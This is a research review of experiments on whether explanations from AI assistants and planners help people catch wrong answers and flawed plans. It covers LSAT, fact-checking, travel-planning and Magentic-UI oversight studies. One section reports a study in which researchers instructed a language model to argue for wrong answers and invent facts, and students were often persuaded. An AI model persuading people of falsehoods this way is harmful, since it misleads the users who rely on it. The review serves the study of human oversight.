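Questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, are the opposite case, because the passage contains everything needed to answer them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports the most favourable result for explanations written by a language model. The 2026 experiment gave people predicted answers to these questions from a model that was right 60% of the time. With the prediction alone, people agreed with 62.5% of the model's right answers and answered correctly in 27.5% of the cases where it was wrong. With the model's explanations, both figures were higher, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

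That accuracy is well above the model's own. Since people still recovered from fewer than half of the model's errors, they must have agreed with at least 87.5% of its right answers. Expert-written explanations helped less, and overall accuracy with them was 55.5%. Judging from the published test statistics, the study had only about 80 to 90 participants across four conditions, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, its direction fits the theory that explanations help when readers can use them to verify an answer.

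Fact-checking lies in between, because the evidence exists but people have to open it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. It was wrong in half of the cases. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty. Both explanations included references to specific passages in two evidence documents. A third group saw only the verdict and the certainty, restated in a sentence.

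Warren and colleagues expected the explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance by pointing out possible inconsistencies. Participants found explanations helpful, particularly for noticing when the AI's output was less reliable, but such ratings don't show whether they accepted fewer wrong verdicts. They used the evidence very differently from the people who saw Theta's answers. Only three of the 208 never opened any evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. They said the evidence was more useful than anything else on the screen.

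The interface probably explains much of this difference. The documents opened inside the page with one click, whereas Theta's links led to outside websites. Warren and colleagues also told participants that the evidence was reasonably reliable. In a pilot, people had focused on the evidence so much that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question for the main experiment, asking participants to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. Doing more research had no downside for them, so rejecting the prediction was easier than rejecting a plan would be for a traveller who wants her trip booked today.

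The experiment is also too small to rule out a modest rise in overreliance. Each group made about 280 judgments of wrong verdicts, so the standard error of the difference between groups is about 4 percentage points. An increase of 5 points, similar to the one for hard factual questions, could easily have gone undetected.

### Assistants that are always wrong

In the experiments described so far, every participant saw both right and wrong answers. Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to discount an assistant that is wrong every time. Students first answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. For the first four, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong. For the fifth, it argued against whatever answer the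 student had given.

| Record over the first four conversations | Students who switched, with feedback | Students who switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

The two columns come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. Students who received feedback learned the correct answer after each conversation. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Most students who received feedback still followed the assistant that was always wrong. The last question was one on which students had been least confident, which made them easier to persuade.

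A third experiment, with 420 students, compared conversations with an AI assistant to one-line hints that gave an answer without reasons. This is the same contrast as between answers with and without explanations, except that a conversation also lets people ask questions. To make persuasion harder, the experiment ended with the question that each student had most confidently answered correctly. The assistant always supported the wrong answer on that question, and students switched to it 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% of the time after a hint.

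Results from the earlier questions in that experiment were more hopeful. Among students who received no feedback and disagreed with the assistant, conversations persuaded 81% when the assistant was right and 48% when it was wrong. Hints persuaded 25% and 32%, respectively. Arguments therefore made students more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but the increase was much larger for right ones. Jones and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the right and wrong arguments came from different assistants, so the comparison needs repeating.

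Students had been confident about those questions. The first experiment ended with questions they were unsure about, and on these, true arguments persuaded 76% of them and false arguments 82%, a difference well within chance. Arguments seem to inform people mainly when they already know enough to test them. The Lisbon traveller can test a claim that the hotel will suit her, but she is much less able to test claims about visa rules, which are the ones she most needs the agent for.

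A fourth experiment compared a language model with human advisers. The model persuaded people in 83% of conversations and the humans in 65%. In the last conversation, humans succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for the model. The model's gap was narrower, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, fluent arguments make it harder for people to tell strong cases from weak ones than human arguments do, though the model's messages were also about four times as long.

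These experiments are closer to a worst case than to ordinary use, because the researchers told the model to persuade people and allowed it to invent facts. But the participants worked without feedback, as people who approve plans often do.

### From single answers to plans

People's ability to judge single answers, whatever it is, could be weaker for plans because plans have many steps. Suppose a user judges each step of a ten-step plan separately, with a d′ of 0.57 per step (the highest value for the exam problems), and approves the plan only if every step seems fine. If she approved each sound step only 75% of the time, as those participants did with right answers, she would approve just 6% of good plans (0.75 to the tenth power). The agent would be unusable at that rate, so she has to be far more lenient about each step.

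To approve 87% of good plans, she has to accept 98.6% of sound steps. With a d′ of 0.57, she will then also accept about 95% of faulty steps. The chance that she approves a plan with one faulty step and nine sound ones is

$$0.986^9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.84$$

She approves 87% of the good plans and 84% of the faulty ones, a d′ of about 0.15 for whole plans. Participants in He and colleagues' study, who saw unedited plans without explanations, trusted 87% of both the correct and the flawed plans. The similar figures don't prove that people judge plans this way, and a user who notices that two steps conflict will do better than calculated here. Still, an explanation that helps a little with each answer may make almost no visible difference to how often users approve long plans. Pointing users to the two or three steps most likely to be wrong would preserve some of the explanation's benefit.

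Most of the experiments also used questions with one right answer. For the Brazil question, any good reason to believe "no" is a reason to reject "yes". But a traveller can reach Lisbon on several suitable flights, and a good reason for choosing one does not make the others wrong. She may sensibly turn down a sound plan because she prefers a different airline, but an exam-style experiment would count that as an error. Researchers studying plans therefore need to ask users separately whether a plan would work and whether they want it. Otherwise, they could mistake an explanation's effect on users' preferences for an effect on their ability to find errors.

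Finally, some errors do not exist yet when the user reads the plan. A hotel room that is available when the user approves the plan may be gone a minute later, and no linked source or careful argument could reveal this in advance. Other errors already exist but appear only when the agent acts, like the missing currency exchange in He and colleagues' experiment. Better explanations can help only with errors that the user could find by checking the plan against something. For the rest, the agent has to stop and ask the user again when a booking does not go as planned.

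## Experiments on minimal and planner-computed explanations

Researchers in explainable planning have tested computed explanations on people, but most of these experiments do not show whether the explanations help people catch plan errors. They measured whether people understood a good plan, liked its explanation or did better at a task with it. They included few or no wrong plans, which are needed to measure a false acceptance rate. Experiments on the length of language-model text come closer to measuring error detection, but they produced short explanations by instructing the model to use few words, not by computing which facts matter.

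### A search-and-rescue game

In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation on people in a mock rescue operation. A robot was inside a damaged building, and 27 participants played its commander, who had an out-of-date map. For each of 12 maps, the robot proposed a route, and participants judged whether it was the best one ("optimal") or merely workable ("satisficing"). They could first ask for an explanation, which appeared as corrections to their map. There were three types:

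- A full explanation gave every difference between the robot's map and the participant's.
- A minimal explanation gave the fewest corrections that made the route the best one.
- A plan-only explanation covered just the actions in the route. It showed that the robot could follow the route, but not always that no better route existed.

A right answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for an explanation lost 5. Asking was therefore worthwhile if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than 5/70, or about 7 percentage points. The researchers also warned that accepting an impossible route would lose 400 points, but none of the routes was impossible.

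Participants who asked for explanations mostly gave the correct answer, whichever type they saw. Chakraborti and colleagues do not report a statistical test comparing minimal and full explanations. The full lists for these maps were fairly short, so leaving out irrelevant facts saved participants little reading.

How the researchers defined a correct answer limits what this result means. After a full or minimal explanation, the correct answer was always "optimal", so a participant who called every route optimal would have been right each time. After a plan-only explanation, the correct answer depended on whether the explanation proved that the route was the best. On five maps it did not, so the researchers counted "satisficing" as correct, even though the route was still the robot's best. The game therefore measured whether people drew the conclusion that the explanation supported. This does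 not show that they would catch a wrong plan, because a user who correctly infers "the coach is best" from "the train line is closed" will make the same inference when a faster tram is running.

The game included some cases like that. Sometimes the robot proposed a compromise, a route that was worse than its best one but needed less explaining. These routes had an average cost of 8.5, compared with 5.5 for the best routes, and needed one correction instead of 2.5. In other cases the robot proposed whatever looked best on the participant's old map, at an average cost of 16 and with an empty explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues note in the published version of the study that participants could not tell a compromise from the robot's best route. Neither version separately reports how participants rated the inferior routes, which would have been the closest thing to a false acceptance rate.

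The rate at which people asked for explanations offers some indirect evidence. In theory, a commander should ask when the route looks worse than another route on her own map, and not otherwise. Participants asked about 60% of the time when the route looked worse, and about a third of the time when it looked best. Treating these as a hit rate and a false alarm rate gives

$$d' = z(0.60) - z(0.33) \approx 0.7$$

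This suggests that people were only moderately good at noticing a better route on the map. The estimate is rough because some people may have noticed the better route but decided not to pay for an explanation, and because the 2018 version counts 447 cases, although 27 people with 12 maps each make only 324. Still, users who don't notice that a plan looks wrong have no reason to ask for an explanation, however good it would be.

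### What people write when they explain a plan

In another part of the study, 22 people played the robot's role. They saw both maps and had to convince a teammate that a route was correct and the best available. Twelve could include anything in their explanations, and they mostly listed every difference between the maps. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the computed minimum.

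So writers told to be brief can produce a minimal explanation if they can see exactly what the reader believes. These writers had the reader's map beside their own, but a language model planning a trip cannot see the traveller's beliefs in this way.

Many participants who had no length limit added written comments, and they were more sure that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some also compared the cost of the route with the cost of alternatives. For the airport trip, such a comparison would list the coach at 90 minutes and the tram at 80, and the user would see the problem at once. A minimal explanation omits these comparisons, so readers have to make them themselves.

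### Explanations that compare plans

Contrastive explanations answer the question "why this plan and not that one?" *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which a program adds the user's alternative to the task as a restriction, plans again and shows the two plans side by side. If a user asked why the agent had not chosen the tram, the program would have to plan the tram trip, and the result would show that the tram is faster. A language model can answer the same question by defending the coach, without planning anything. However, the computed comparison only helps users who think to ask about the tram.

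Ten participants tried the method. They generally found the comparisons useful for understanding how the planner worked, although some did not find them useful for their own goals. Several wanted the reasons behind the plan as well as the differences, and one wanted the explanation "in the format of a sentence", which a language model could easily supply. The study collected ratings and comments, so it does not show whether the comparisons helped participants notice bad plans.

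Other studies tested which explanations people prefer. When two explanations are equally short and sufficient, a planner has no formal reason to choose between them. *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation* (Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) found that people preferred explanations about the effects of actions. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 people chose from pairs of explanations the one that better helped them understand an agent's behaviour. Such preferences can guide designers, but people may prefer explanations that are no better at revealing errors, such as the one-sided explanations that participants found so helpful in the study by Palod and colleagues.

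*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) comes closest of the planning studies to measuring error detection. Participants judged whether an agent's plan was the best one for their own preferences. The explanations compared the plan with alternatives on the relevant qualities, as one might compare a coach and a tram on time and price. They significantly improved the accuracy of participants' judgments and their confidence.

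Some plans served priorities other than the user's, such as saving money in the airport case when the traveller cared about time. Participants were less likely to judge these plans correctly (the paper gives a factor of 0.36). This matters because current travel agents fail mainly by not meeting the traveller's preferences. The explanations helped across all the plans together, but participants still found unsuitable plans harder to recognise than suitable ones.

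*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations of conflicts between goals with 100 people in each of three planning tasks. Users could ask why a plan left out something they wanted, and the program listed what they would have to give up to get it. People with access to these explanations found better trade-offs than people without them. This is an objective result rather than a preference rating, but participants were choosing among goals, not looking for faults in a plan.

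| Study | What people did | Did it measure whether they caught wrong plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | Judged whether a robot's route was optimal | No: no impossible routes, and no separate ratings for inferior ones |
| Zahedi and colleagues | Showed which explanations they preferred | No |
| Krarup and colleagues | Rated and discussed comparisons of plans | No |
| *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* | Judged whether a plan was best for their preferences | Partly: some plans did not suit the user |
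| Eifler and colleagues | Chose which goals to pursue | No |

### Computed content in a language model's words

In all of these studies, a program generated the explanations, and none tested the effect of having a language model rewrite them. The closest test is the user study by Fouilhé and colleagues, in which a planner computed the content of every explanation. One group read this content in fixed templates, and the other read it through a chat interface based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

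The 131 participants planned a family's afternoon by choosing from 19 activities, each worth one to three points. They could not fit them all in, and the best possible selection was worth 27 points. Participants had 15 minutes and earned £4.20 plus a bonus of up to £5. Neither the planner nor the language model had the point values, so they could report which activities fitted together but not which selection was best.

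The explanations were built from conflicts and corrections. A conflict is a set of activities that can't all happen, but dropping any one of them makes the rest possible. A correction is a set of activities whose removal resolves every conflict, but only if all of them are removed. The task had 224 conflicts and 313 corrections, far too many to read. If a participant asked how to fit in cooking dinner, the program found the relevant ones, and the chat interface might answer that she would have to cancel the children's match.

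| | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average score (out of 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the best selection | 9 | 10 |
| Average time | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |
| Correlation between questions and score | −0.16 (not significant) | 0.33 (significant) |

The average scores were nearly equal. With standard deviations of 4.4 and 4.3, the difference between them and its 95% margin of error are

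$$0.3 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{4.4^2}{65} + \frac{4.3^2}{66}} \approx 0.3 \pm 1.5$$

The language model might therefore have raised the average score by as much as 1.8 points or lowered it by as much as 1.2. Again, the improvement was clearer in participants' opinions than in their results. They rated the language model's explanations significantly more helpful, both for improving their plans and for making the task easier.

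Fouilhé and colleagues report that people who asked the language model more questions tended to score higher, but found no such pattern in the template group. They suggest that the chat interface helps people who engage with it. Another possibility is that motivated participants both ask more questions and score higher, but we would then expect the same correlation in the template group.

The interfaces differed in more than wording. Only the chat interface suggested questions, and participants took 61.7% of their questions from those suggestions. They could also type their own questions, ask follow-ups and get one answer that covered many activities. On average, their 11.4 questions triggered the equivalent of 41.7 queries to the planner. Any of these features could explain the higher ratings. A test of wording alone would give both groups the same buttons and questions and vary only the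 sentences in the answers.

The study cannot show whether fluent wording makes people accept bad plans, because participants never saw a plan. They chose activities and learned whether the selection was possible and which other activities it allowed. The planner determined what was possible, so participants had no planner errors to catch.

The language model could have introduced errors of its own. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether its explanations were correct, calling this "out of scope". They did check how it interpreted 100 of the participants' questions, and 91 were interpreted correctly. Some of the other nine went directly to the model that writes the answers when the planner should have computed something first.

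One example in the model's instructions shows how a small change of wording can make an explanation false. Alice's basketball training, her outing with friends and the parent's laundry form a three-way conflict, so any two of them are possible. If the model shortened this to "basketball clashes with the laundry", the sentence would be clear and brief, but a parent who believed it would give up one of the two needlessly. The model's instructions were to base its answers on the computed conflicts, but also to "be as concise as possible". A minimal conflict is already as short as it can be, so omitting any part makes it false.

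### Checking a rewritten explanation

Such mistakes are hard to detect by comparing the vocabulary of the two texts. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite comparisons between 153 pairs of plans. The plans came from 18 runs of a task in which a person and a robot inspected computer drives. A program first wrote each comparison from a database of facts about the plans, such as their duration and number of steps. The language model then had to make the text shorter and easier while keeping its meaning.

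At the highest level of detail, the average length fell from 1,789 words to 132, and a standard readability score rose from 48 to 85. This is an advantage because few users would read 1,789 words about two plans. To check that the shorter text kept the meaning, the researchers compared how often words appeared in each version. Average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they describe as high semantic fidelity.

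That measure ignores word order. "Plan X is cheaper than plan Y" and "plan Y is cheaper than plan X" contain the same words, so they would score a perfect 1, though a user who read the wrong version would choose the wrong plan. No people read the explanations in this evaluation, so it doesn't show whether the shorter texts led to better decisions. Because the facts are in a database, a program could check the costs and durations in the rewritten text against it.

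### Shorter text by instruction

Most language-model explanations are produced without a planner, and the usual way to shorten them is to ask the model for fewer words. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects people's confidence in single answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their main experiment on length, 179 participants each saw 40 trivia or exam questions with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

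The explanations came in three lengths. Long ones, written without a length instruction, had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Short ones, written under an instruction to use as few words as possible, had a median of 24 to 34. The third kind gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." The researchers also varied whether the model sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure.

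People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident when there were no reasons. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data favoured no difference over a difference by about four to one. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, an AUC can be converted to sensitivity:

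$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC})$$

This gives about 0.14 for long explanations and 0.25 for no reasons. The long explanations, at around a hundred words, therefore made people more confident but no better at judging the answers.

Sensitivity was low, probably because most participants lacked the knowledge to check the answers and the model's stated confidence in this experiment was unrelated to whether it was right. In a separate experiment with ordinary explanations, the AUC was about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities did much better, at 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations left out.

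Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording reflected those probabilities. They kept only the cases in which the model's wording was unsure when its internal probability was low and sure when it was high. People's ratings in these cases better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On the exam questions, people also had to choose an answer themselves, and their choices did not become more accurate because they rarely had a better answer. A user reviewing a plan can do more with a warning, since she can reject the plan or check a timetable.

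The value of asking for short text depends on how often the AI is right. The researchers chose questions on which the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and people were generally overconfident about the exam answers, so lower confidence was an improvement. If 19 plans in 20 are right, the same loss of confidence could mainly make users reject good plans. Shortening the text changes how willing people are to accept answers in general, and this experiment gives no reason to expect that it also helps them find the one bad plan.

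### How much an agent should say

*What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) examined how much an agent should report while it works. Its 45 participants used two versions of an in-car assistant, with and without a simulated driving task. One version announced its planned steps and intermediate results, such as the contact it had found and the charging stop it had added. The other stayed silent until it had finished.

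With the updates, the assistant seemed much faster (an effect of 1.01 standard deviations), and people trusted it somewhat more (0.38) and reported slightly less effort (−0.26). The experiment did not measure whether people noticed mistakes, and their higher trust is not evidence that they would. The updates could plausibly help, since a driver who hears the wrong surname can object before the car sets off in the wrong direction.

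In interviews, participants wanted a new assistant to explain a lot at first and less as it proved reliable, but to give more detail again for unfamiliar, ambiguous or high-stakes requests. This is sensible if the assistant recognises those requests. The danger is a later error in a task that looks routine, when the assistant gives less detail and the user has probably also stopped checking closely, as regular AI users told Dissanayake and colleagues.

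What an explanation reports may matter more than how much it reports. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), participants had to guess the goal of a robot in a simulated warehouse as it described its plan one action at a time. In one condition, a program put the most informative actions first, and in two others the order was fixed. With the program's order, participants guessed the goal correctly 85% of the time after hearing 20% of the plan, or about two actions. They needed half of the plan to do as well with one fixed order and almost all of it with the other.

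This is good evidence for computed selection, because people heard the same number of actions in each condition and only the choice of actions differed. It is also relevant to one kind of plan error, since a user who quickly grasps what the agent is trying to do can tell whether it has misread her request. But two informative actions will not reveal a missing visa or a hotel booked for the wrong night, and if a summary makes the goal obvious, she might even decide she needn't read the rest.

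A robot study, *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021), suggests a similar limit. Its program generated explanations by picking out the key points of a plan. Participants gave these explanations an average score above 4 for conveying the reason for the next action, but only 3.38 when they had to predict the whole route, and many wanted more detail about the route. Approving a plan is more like predicting the whole route, because the user has to judge the entire plan before it starts.

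An agent told to be brief may cut either the details of a plan or the reasons for it. *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* (2025) independently varies how precisely a robot describes what it is doing and whether it gives a reason. For a traveller checking an itinerary, losing "Tuesday, 18:40" is worse than losing a sentence about having time to rest.

### Brevity by instruction and minimality by computation

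The experiments on length do not show how well minimal explanations work. Steyvers and colleagues shortened text without controlling which facts remained. Fouilhé and colleagues combined computed minimal content with a language model's wording, but their participants had no plans to check. No published experiment appears to combine computed minimal explanations, a language model's wording and planted plan errors.

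Experiments with planner-computed explanations are harder to set up than those with ordinary language-model explanations, because researchers can't simply plant an impossible step. A planner won't produce a valid explanation for a plan that fails in its own model. Researchers have to introduce errors another way, and a minimal explanation should help users catch some of these errors more than others.

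If the planner's data are out of date, users should find the false fact more easily in a one-sentence explanation than in a list of ten. Neither format would reveal needs missing from the planner's model. If the language model introduces the error while rewriting a correct explanation, the user may reject a good plan or give up an activity that would have fitted. Showing some participants the planner's original template would reveal how often that happens and whether people notice.

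## Experiments that put a plan's assumptions in front of users

A minimal explanation can't expose a mistaken belief that the user and the planner share, but stating the plan's assumptions might. Ghosh and colleagues tested a quiz that asked people to think about the assumptions behind AI-written plans. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports tests of an interface that listed an agent's assumptions beside its finished work. Neither study clearly shows that presenting assumptions helped people catch more errors, though a probable coding mistake makes Ghosh and colleagues' result hard to interpret.

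### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before they can continue. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. For example, a hospital might require doctors to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed in 2021 that such steps reduced overreliance on AI advice more than explanations did, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

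Some forcing functions are partial explanations, which withhold some of the AI's reasons so that the reader has to work them out. A partial explanation can look like a minimal explanation from explainable planning, but it leaves out facts the reader needs rather than unnecessary ones.

### A quiz about the assumptions behind a plan

Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review plans for five writing tasks and the drafts based on those plans. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the plans and drafts in advance, and the researchers told it to put a fault in three of the plans.

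| Task | Fault in the plan |
|---|---|
| Library notice (warm-up) | None |
| Report on user reviews of an app | A wrong step: emphasise the positives, though many reviews are complaints |
| Essay in favour of importing prescription drugs | None |
| Summary of council minutes for the mayor | A missing step: nothing covers the follow-up actions |
| News summary for the Anne Frank House | Two needless steps, one of them about the symbolic importance of the diary |

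Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were to use. What happened next depended on their group:

- 60 people simply clicked a button to proceed.
- 45 took a quiz about the plan's assumptions.
- 50 answered what-if questions, in which they chose the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed.
- 59 did the quiz and then the what-if questions.

All participants then rated the plan's readiness again and wrote feedback for the AI, with a possible bonus for good feedback. The researchers counted a response as accurate if the participant identified the fault in the feedback or correctly reported that there was none. Rejecting a faulty plan for an unrelated reason did not count as accurate.

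In the quiz, participants picked at least one step of the plan and said what it assumed. One item concerned the faulty step in the app-review plan, which was to emphasise commonly cited positives and prioritise general improvements in usability. Participants could select any of these answers (paraphrased here):

- Highlighting the positives keeps up the team's confidence, which matters most.
- A balanced view of positives and negatives is more persuasive.
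- Other (in the participant's own words).

There was no official right answer, but someone considering the first option may remember that the product team wanted insights to guide its strategy, which praise alone would not provide. The second option almost states the correction.

### What the quiz changed

People who took the quiz accepted fewer faulty plans and drafts than people who answered what-if questions (p = 0.008 after correcting for multiple comparisons). The published effect size, Cramér's V, is 0.19. For two groups of similar size, it translates into a difference in acceptance rates of roughly

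$$\Delta \approx 2V\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where p is the average rate in the two groups. If p was between 20% and 80%, the difference was between 15 and 19 percentage points. That would be a useful improvement, but what-if questions are not what most users see now. Compared with no prompt at all, the quiz made no significant difference to overreliance. The what-if group had the highest false acceptance rate of the four, so part of the gap may come from what-if questions making people worse.

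The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of the quiz over no prompt. The quiz group made 135 judgments of faulty plans and the no-prompt group made 180. At rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, even if judgments by the same person are independent. An experiment of this size would miss a true fall of 10 percentage points more than half the time.

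The quiz group also had the lowest rate of wrongly rejecting sound plans, though none of the differences in that rate was statistically significant. If the group really accepted fewer faulty plans and more sound ones than the other groups, its sensitivity was higher.

Uneven dropout may also have skewed the comparison. People were assigned to the four groups in rotation, so the groups should have started out nearly equal in size. The quiz group ended with 45 people and the no-prompt group with 60, and the researchers attribute the final differences to dropout. If impatient people were more likely to abandon the quiz, those who stayed may have been more careful reviewers from the start. However, the group that did both exercises also took the quiz, and it ended with 59 people.

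People in the quiz group were the most likely to change their readiness rating after the prompt, and significantly more likely than people with no prompt. The difference was not significant in a statistical model that accounted for individual traits and repeated measurements. The measure counts any change, including a switch from a correct judgment to a wrong one.

Overall mental effort did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. According to the paper's summary, users found the what-if questions more helpful than the quiz, but the difference in ratings was not significant. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both, six preferred the quiz and four preferred the what-if questions.

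### Two analyses that point in opposite directions

The paper analyses accuracy in two ways. In a simple comparison, the quiz group was the most accurate and the what-if group the least accurate, a significant difference. A regression model that adjusts for the task, participants' traits and the fact that each person made several judgments ranks the four groups in the reverse order.

| Group | Rank in the simple comparison | Adjusted accuracy in the model | Adjusted accuracy if the model's outcome is reversed |
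|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption quiz | 1st | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| No prompt | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| What-if questions | 4th | 58% | 42% |

The model expresses the difference between the quiz and no prompt as an odds ratio. The odds of an accurate response are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so the ratio is

$$\frac{0.33/0.67}{0.52/0.48} \approx 0.45$$

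If the result is taken literally, the quiz cut the odds of an accurate response by more than half, which would be a strong reason not to use it.

The most likely explanation is that the data fed to the model coded wrong responses as 1 and right ones as 0. The best evidence is that people were less accurate on the three tasks with faults than on the two without in the simple comparison, but more accurate on those three in the model. Everyone did all five tasks, so differences between the people in each group can't explain this reversal. The appendix also fits a coding mistake, because it describes the quiz's low odds as fewer incorrect judgments and the model's results as consistent with the simple comparison.

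Some of the text suggests otherwise. The appendix defines 1 as a correct response, and its summary of the findings gives the quiz the lowest adjusted accuracy. The personality results are inconclusive. If the coding is reversed, open-minded people were more accurate, as one would expect, but people who enjoy thinking were slightly less accurate, which is odd.

If the outcome is indeed reversed, the quiz raised the odds of an accurate response by a factor of about 2.2 compared with no prompt (95% interval 1.3 to 3.7), which would be stronger support for the quiz than the paper claims. But the two p-values reported for that comparison also conflict. One is 0.002, and the other, corrected for comparing several groups, is 0.33. A standard correction for four groups would raise 0.002 only to about 0.01, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

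Rerunning the model on the original data would resolve both problems. Until someone does, the simple comparison is safer to rely on. It favours the quiz over what-if questions but doesn't establish whether the quiz is better than using neither.

### Why a quiz is different from a list

Even a clear benefit from the quiz would not show that a list of assumptions works, because readers can skip a list. The quiz requires users to look at a step, consider its assumptions and choose an answer. In the interviews, people often went back to the source documents while answering, including some who had barely looked at them before.

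The quiz has a weakness that a list does not, because participants had to answer for only one step before continuing. Someone who picked a step at random from the six in the app-review plan would have had a one in six chance of picking the faulty one. Participants answered for more than one step on average, but the quiz did not direct them to the step that most needed attention.

A missing step is a particular problem because there is no step to ask about. In the council task, GPT-4o happened to attach a useful option to the last step, which said that action items are not what the executive needs to know about. Anyone who read that option could notice the missing step by comparing it with the request, which asked for action items, but people who skipped the item got no such hint.

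GPT-4o wrote the quiz's answer options as well as the plans, and it made mistakes in the options. One option for the app-review task refers to a 300-word limit, but the task has no word limit and the draft is over 500 words. In the appendix, three questions repeat the wording of an earlier step instead of the step they are about. If participants saw them in that form, some answered questions about the wrong step. An agent that lists its own assumptions could likewise invent requirements the user never gave, and the user might then waste time on them or come to believe them.

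Errors were also easier to find in the experiment than in many real plans, because the request, the sources and the draft were all on the screen and participants could find every fault by careful reading. But some of the faults were matters of judgment. A participant who thought a sentence about the diary belonged in a summary for the Anne Frank House would have counted as missing an error.

### Listing assumptions beside a finished task

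*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants often overlooked assumptions that the agent didn't point out. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed. The agent had raised the question with one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

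In the second study, people judged whether the agent's answers to factual questions were right, using three kinds of summary of its work. A flowchart showed the agent's actions as linked boxes. A citation summary justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, each marked as met or not, and the agent's assumptions.

| Format | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
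|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation summary | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The comparison is weak evidence that the specification works best. The gap between 39% and 65% has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. Each format also had its own questions, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the errors in the specification group may have been easier to spot. Participants could also reply that they had insufficient information, which counted as catching the error on some questions but not others.

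Many of the people who accepted wrong answers said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. People caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, the format that most emphasised the process. A plan shown for approval is almost entirely process, so a reader who approves it because she would have taken similar steps may miss that one of the plan's steps uses a wrong price.

### A faster check that caught no more errors

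For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the agent's full log and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half of the results were wrong. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes for each result.

| | Ordinary log | With requirements and assumptions | Effect size g (95% interval) |
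|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they caught an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for small samples. For the time taken to catch an error, it is

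$$g = \frac{229.6 - 270.8}{61.7} \times \left(1 - \frac{3}{4 \times 24 - 1}\right) \approx -0.65$$

where 61.7 is the pooled standard deviation in seconds and 24 is the number of judgments minus two. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The intervals are so wide that the new interface might have made error finding much faster or slightly slower. Only the interval for confidence after missing an error excludes zero, and it does so barely.

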